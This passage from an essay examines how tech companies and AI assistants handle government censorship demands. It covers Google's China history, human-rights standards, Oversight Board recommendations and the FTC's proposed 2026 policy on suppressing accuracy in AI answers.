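Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of Chinese searches. Out of 1,000 ordinary searches, google.cn would give incomplete results fewer than 20 times, while google.com would fail about 100 times. The filtered site was clearly better by that count, but the count gives a search for the weather the same weight as a search for news of an arrested relative. The removals also affected the subjects on which Chinese users had the fewest other sources.

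On those subjects, users may not have lost much, since the network operators were already blocking many of the searches. The main change was that Google's own staff now did some of the filtering. The central disagreement about complicity is whether that matters when users receive roughly the same information. Someone who judges a company only by what users can read will see little harm in google.cn, while someone who thinks a company should not itself censor will object even if no user is worse off.

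The notices may have influenced competitors. According to Human Rights Watch, Yahoo filtered its Chinese search engine about as heavily as Baidu did, and much more heavily than Google or Microsoft's MSN. In late July 2006 Yahoo added its own notice, perhaps in response to criticism of its secrecy.

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. It also complained of new attempts over the previous year to limit free speech online, and said it would stop filtering its search results. On 22 March it began sending visitors from google.cn to its unfiltered site in Hong Kong. Two days later, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, held a hearing on what Chinese censorship meant for free expression and American companies.

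Google's withdrawal gives some support to each side. Google had tried to comply within limits, and those limits came under pressure within four years, as critics would have expected, although the break-in was not a demand for filtering. But leaving did not make China freer. Network operators filtered the Hong Kong site, as they had filtered google.com before 2006, and the authorities have blocked Google's search engine almost completely since 2014.

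Microsoft stayed in China, and its record there weakens the argument that users are better off with a restricted foreign service. Citizen Lab found in 2023 that Bing censored politics and religion more than Baidu did. A foreign company adds to what people can learn only if it filters less than its local rivals or tells users more about what it filters.

In August 2018, The Intercept reported that Google was secretly building a search app for China under the name Dragonfly. The app would have removed websites that China blocks and returned nothing for some sensitive searches. It would have kept a notice that legal requirements might have affected the results. But The Intercept later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers, which would have abandoned the privacy safeguard of 2006. Many employees protested, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee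 that the company had ended the project. Dragonfly shows why notice is not enough by itself, since the app could have told users it was censoring a search and still recorded who made it.

### What human-rights standards require

Google devised its own safeguards. An outside standard would let a company justify its decisions by something other than its own preferences. The usual starting point is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders.

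Article 19 permits a restriction only if it is set out in law and is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A government therefore cannot ban a whole subject if a narrower rule would achieve the same purpose.

Thailand's lèse-majesté law meets the first condition because it is on the statute book. The government can argue that the law protects the king's reputation and public order, but neither purpose seems to require long prison sentences for insults. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, has expressed concern about such laws, and the Oversight Board considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the treaty.

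European bans on Holocaust denial are harder to judge, because a company could find support from the UN Human Rights Committee for either following or rejecting them. In 1996 the Committee upheld France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, but in 2011 it wrote that laws penalizing opinions about historical facts violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The treaty binds governments rather than companies, and not every government has accepted it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights fill part of this gap because they cover companies, but they are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the applicable law. Where it conflicts with human rights, they should look for ways to honour those rights as far as they can and be able to show what they tried. Companies are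 not told to break the law, but they still have this responsibility when they comply with a legal order.

The Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found in 2008, has turned this into more practical guidelines. Suppose a ministry phones a company and asks that its assistant stop discussing a corruption case. Under the guidelines, the company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis. It should interpret the demand narrowly, so an order about one false allegation does not become a ban on discussing the minister. If the order appears to violate domestic law or human rights, the company should consider challenging it. If it restricts the information, it should tell users what it has done and on whose authority, unless the law prohibits this.

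A procedure like this is useful because companies cannot avoid every country with a questionable speech law. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime. Many rarely enforce the law, so a company that restricted its assistant in all 160 would censor far more than the authorities ask.

### Four responses to the same demand

Suppose a government bans any statement that police killed people at a demonstration last year. A user in that country asks an assistant what happened there. The company could respond in four ways:

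| Response | What the user sees | What the user can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | A notice that the service is unavailable | The user needs another source for everything |
| Block locally, with notice | An account of the demonstration, and a notice that local law prevents the service from describing police conduct | Something is missing, the law is the reason, and a foreign source may have it |
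| Omit silently | An account of the march and the speeches | Nothing, because the answer looks complete |
| Change the account | "The demonstration ended peacefully." | Nothing, and the user now believes something false |

If a company leaves the country or tells users that it has blocked an answer, they have a reason to look elsewhere, for example by asking a relative abroad. If the assistant silently omits a fact, the user doesn't know to search for it, even if it would be easy to find. An altered account of events also makes the truth harder to accept later. If a cousin mentions the deaths, the user has what seems like an independent source that contradicts the cousin.

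These effects are probably stronger with assistants than with search engines. A page of search results offers several sources, so if one is missing, the others are still visible. An assistant combines its sources into one answer, and few people check them. Pew research found that people clicked on a source in the AI summaries above search results only 1 percent of the time, according to *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

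An omission misleads users when the assistant would have included the fact if not for the government's demand, and users have no way to know this. Every answer leaves something out, but ordinary selection depends on what helps the user.

The defender could also point out that, for a user with a medical question, a partly silent service is better than none. But that does not justify the silence, because the company can usually keep answering medical questions while openly declining to discuss the demonstration.

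Democratic approval of a law doesn't justify silent omissions either. If a company obeys a law because voters approved it, voters should be able to see what the law does, and a silent omission hides the evidence they would need to change their minds. Schrage said that Google removed illegal results only from the relevant national version, such as its French site, and displayed a notice so that users could hold their legal systems accountable.

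Limiting a block to one country also matters. The Oversight Board describes geo-blocking, in which a company hides content in one country and keeps it available elsewhere, as a less restrictive way to follow a law that violates human rights. A social network can do this fairly easily with a post. An AI company can do it with a filter, but not with a restriction that it has trained into a model used worldwide.

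### When a notice is illegal or not enough

Some governments do not want users to know what is missing. A precise notice about the demonstration would suggest that the police had done something worth hiding. The Global Network Initiative's guidelines cover this situation with an exception for cases where giving notice is illegal, but that exception is most useful to the most restrictive governments.

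A company still has several options before it resorts to silence. It can explain on its sign-up page that the service follows local law and leaves out some political information. It can have the assistant decline to answer without giving a reason, which at least shows users that it is avoiding the question. It can switch off all answers on domestic politics. It can also publish the government's demand in another country, if this would not endanger local staff.

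Each option tells the user less than a specific notice would, and some may be unavailable. China's national standard discourages companies from refusing ordinary questions, so even an open refusal could count against a company there. If the law requires a company both to answer and to hide that the answer is incomplete, the company can obey only by misleading people. The case for withdrawing the service, or at least the affected feature, is then much stronger than it is when the company can give notice.

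Telling users that an answer is restricted, where the law allows it, does not give them the missing information or justify an unjust government demand. A user who asks about a demonstration and gets the same warning that appears on every political question learns that the assistant is censored but nothing about the demonstration. People with a VPN and a second language can more easily look for the information elsewhere. Honest compliance requires at least a warning, but a company still has to decide whether it should comply at all.

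### The Oversight Board's proposals

The Oversight Board wants companies to report government requests that affect a model's answers, from the choice of training text to changes after release. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights. When a restriction affects an answer, the Board wants companies to tell the user which country and which restriction are involved.

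The Board's recommended notices would cover informal government pressure as well as laws. That would close a loophole, because an official can ask a company to remove something under the company's own rules and leave no legal order to report. In an earlier case about social media, the Board asked Meta to publish separate counts of government requests that relied on Meta's rules and those that relied on national law. It also asked Meta to tell users when a government request had led to a removal, which Meta began doing in 2024.

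Notices on individual answers will work better for restrictions imposed by filters than for those learned in training. Software that blocks an answer can also display the reason. Caution learned in training has no comparable event to trigger a notice, and the developer may not know which examples made a model cautious about the Thai king. If companies asked models to write their own notices, users might get more explanations that are unreliable, like Gemini's references to lèse-majesté.

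For trained habits, the Board's other recommendations are more realistic. It wants developers to test for restrictive laws that their models have picked up unintentionally, correct the effects, and inform the businesses that build on the models. For instance, a developer could publish refusal rates by country in its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checking could explain many of the effects the Board found. If so, better testing would help more than notices.

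### The FTC's proposed policy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has treated hidden changes to AI answers as a form of deception. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it for comment (FTC, 2026).

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the FTC's reasoning. Companies present their assistants as accurate and objective, so consumers reasonably expect them to be. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other, undisclosed aim may therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Mistakes that come from the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception. A company may avoid liability by disclosing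 the aim, but the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

The proposal grew out of a domestic dispute in which President Trump ordered the FTC, in December 2025, to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The proposal's main target is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that sold Americans an assistant it described as objective and secretly trained it to follow the Chinese government's positions.

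In an August 2025 letter to technology companies, FTC chairman Ferguson warned that they might censor Americans even where a foreign law did not require it, because a single worldwide policy is simpler to run. In an accompanying announcement, the FTC named the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act as sources of pressure to censor.

The proposal is about deliberate steering, so it would miss many of the restrictions that auditors have found. If a model learned its caution about the Thai king from news reports, the company did not choose that caution and might not know about it. FDD asked the FTC to go further and require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by hostile states. An assistant could do this for web pages it has just retrieved, but not reliably for what it learned in training, where state media is mixed with everything else.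 Somebody would also have to decide which states to label as hostile. FDD's examples of governments that try to shape AI answers include Turkey, a NATO member.

The most fundamental criticism came from three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). They argue that a language model has no neutral original state for a company to depart from, because developers make value judgements throughout training. They say an official test of accuracy would therefore let the government decide which opinions count as distortion, in violation of the First Amendment. They compare this to an agency ordering newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a disclaimer. They add that a later commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science.

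This objection is convincing against a general standard of accuracy, but less so against a narrow duty to disclose differences between countries, because the company's answers in other countries provide a comparison. If ChatGPT mentions a fact in Sydney and a legal filter removes it in Bangkok, anyone can see that the company has changed something without needing a theory of neutrality. The comparison does not show which answer is better, and a compulsory notice could still raise free-speech problems in the United States, but the government would not have to judge whether either answer is true.

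In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) reads the proposal more narrowly. Under the proposal's legal reasoning, the FTC could sue over what a company claims about its model, but not over the opinions in the model's answers. A company could build an openly partisan assistant as long as it did not promise otherwise. The weak point is that the FTC infers a promise of objectivity from general marketing, although it once rejected a similarly broad theory in a case about tractors with a safety defect. Moriarty also doubts that the policy could override state laws, since a company can usually obey the state and tell its customers that it has done so. A company can do the same under most foreign laws, except those that forbid it to tell customers.

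Other critics object to the FTC's proposal for different reasons. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that consumers deserve to know about hidden objectives but objects that the FTC treats vague advertising as a promise. The National Consumer Law Center says the proposal wrongly equates correcting bias with reducing accuracy, and so would discourage companies from following anti-discrimination law. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warn against replacing many regulators with one that is just as burdensome. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board measured actual refusals.

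The comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the responses, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version as of early December 2026. The proposal therefore shows how the FTC might argue a case but imposes no new duty on companies.

### Whether one standard for everyone would be fairer

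A company could avoid differences between markets by giving everyone the same answers, but it would have to choose those answers, and an American company would probably start from American norms. A German user might then find the assistant too willing to write Nazi slogans, and an Indian user might find it careless about religion. Both could fairly complain that the company had applied a foreign society's values without telling them. Ferguson makes the same complaint about European law from the American side.

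International human-rights law has a better claim to worldwide use than any one country's rules, because governments from every region have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some governments still regard its usual interpretation as Western. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian states accepted that human rights are universal but insisted on considering each region's history, culture and religion. Article 19 of the covenant leaves some room for this, since it allows restrictions that protect public morals or reputations.

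A government's rules do not necessarily reflect its society's values, however. Schrage cited a 2005 survey of internet users in five Chinese cities by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Large majorities wanted controls on pornography and violence, but only 7.6 percent wanted controls on political content. The survey is old and covered only city users. Fear of the authorities would probably have raised the figure for political controls, so it cannot easily explain the low result. A company that defended political censorship as respect for Chinese culture would have had little support from these users.

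How uniform an assistant's answers should be across countries also depends on the request. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is a factual question with the same answer everywhere, so a company can't justify changing its answer for one market as adapting to local taste. Companies have more room to vary whether an assistant will write a rude limerick about a king, provided that the restriction applies only in that king's country. If users ask whether a country should have a king at all, the assistant can describe the disagreement and let users in every country make up their own minds.

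Requiring companies to tell users everywhere when local law has shortened an answer would impose less than requiring the same answers everywhere. A Thai user who sees such a notice can accept the law as wise or look for the missing information, and the company does not have to take a position on the monarchy. But even this requirement reflects a value judgment that adults should be able to know when someone is withholding information from them. A government that bans the notice rejects that judgment, and a company operating there has to side with either the government or the user.
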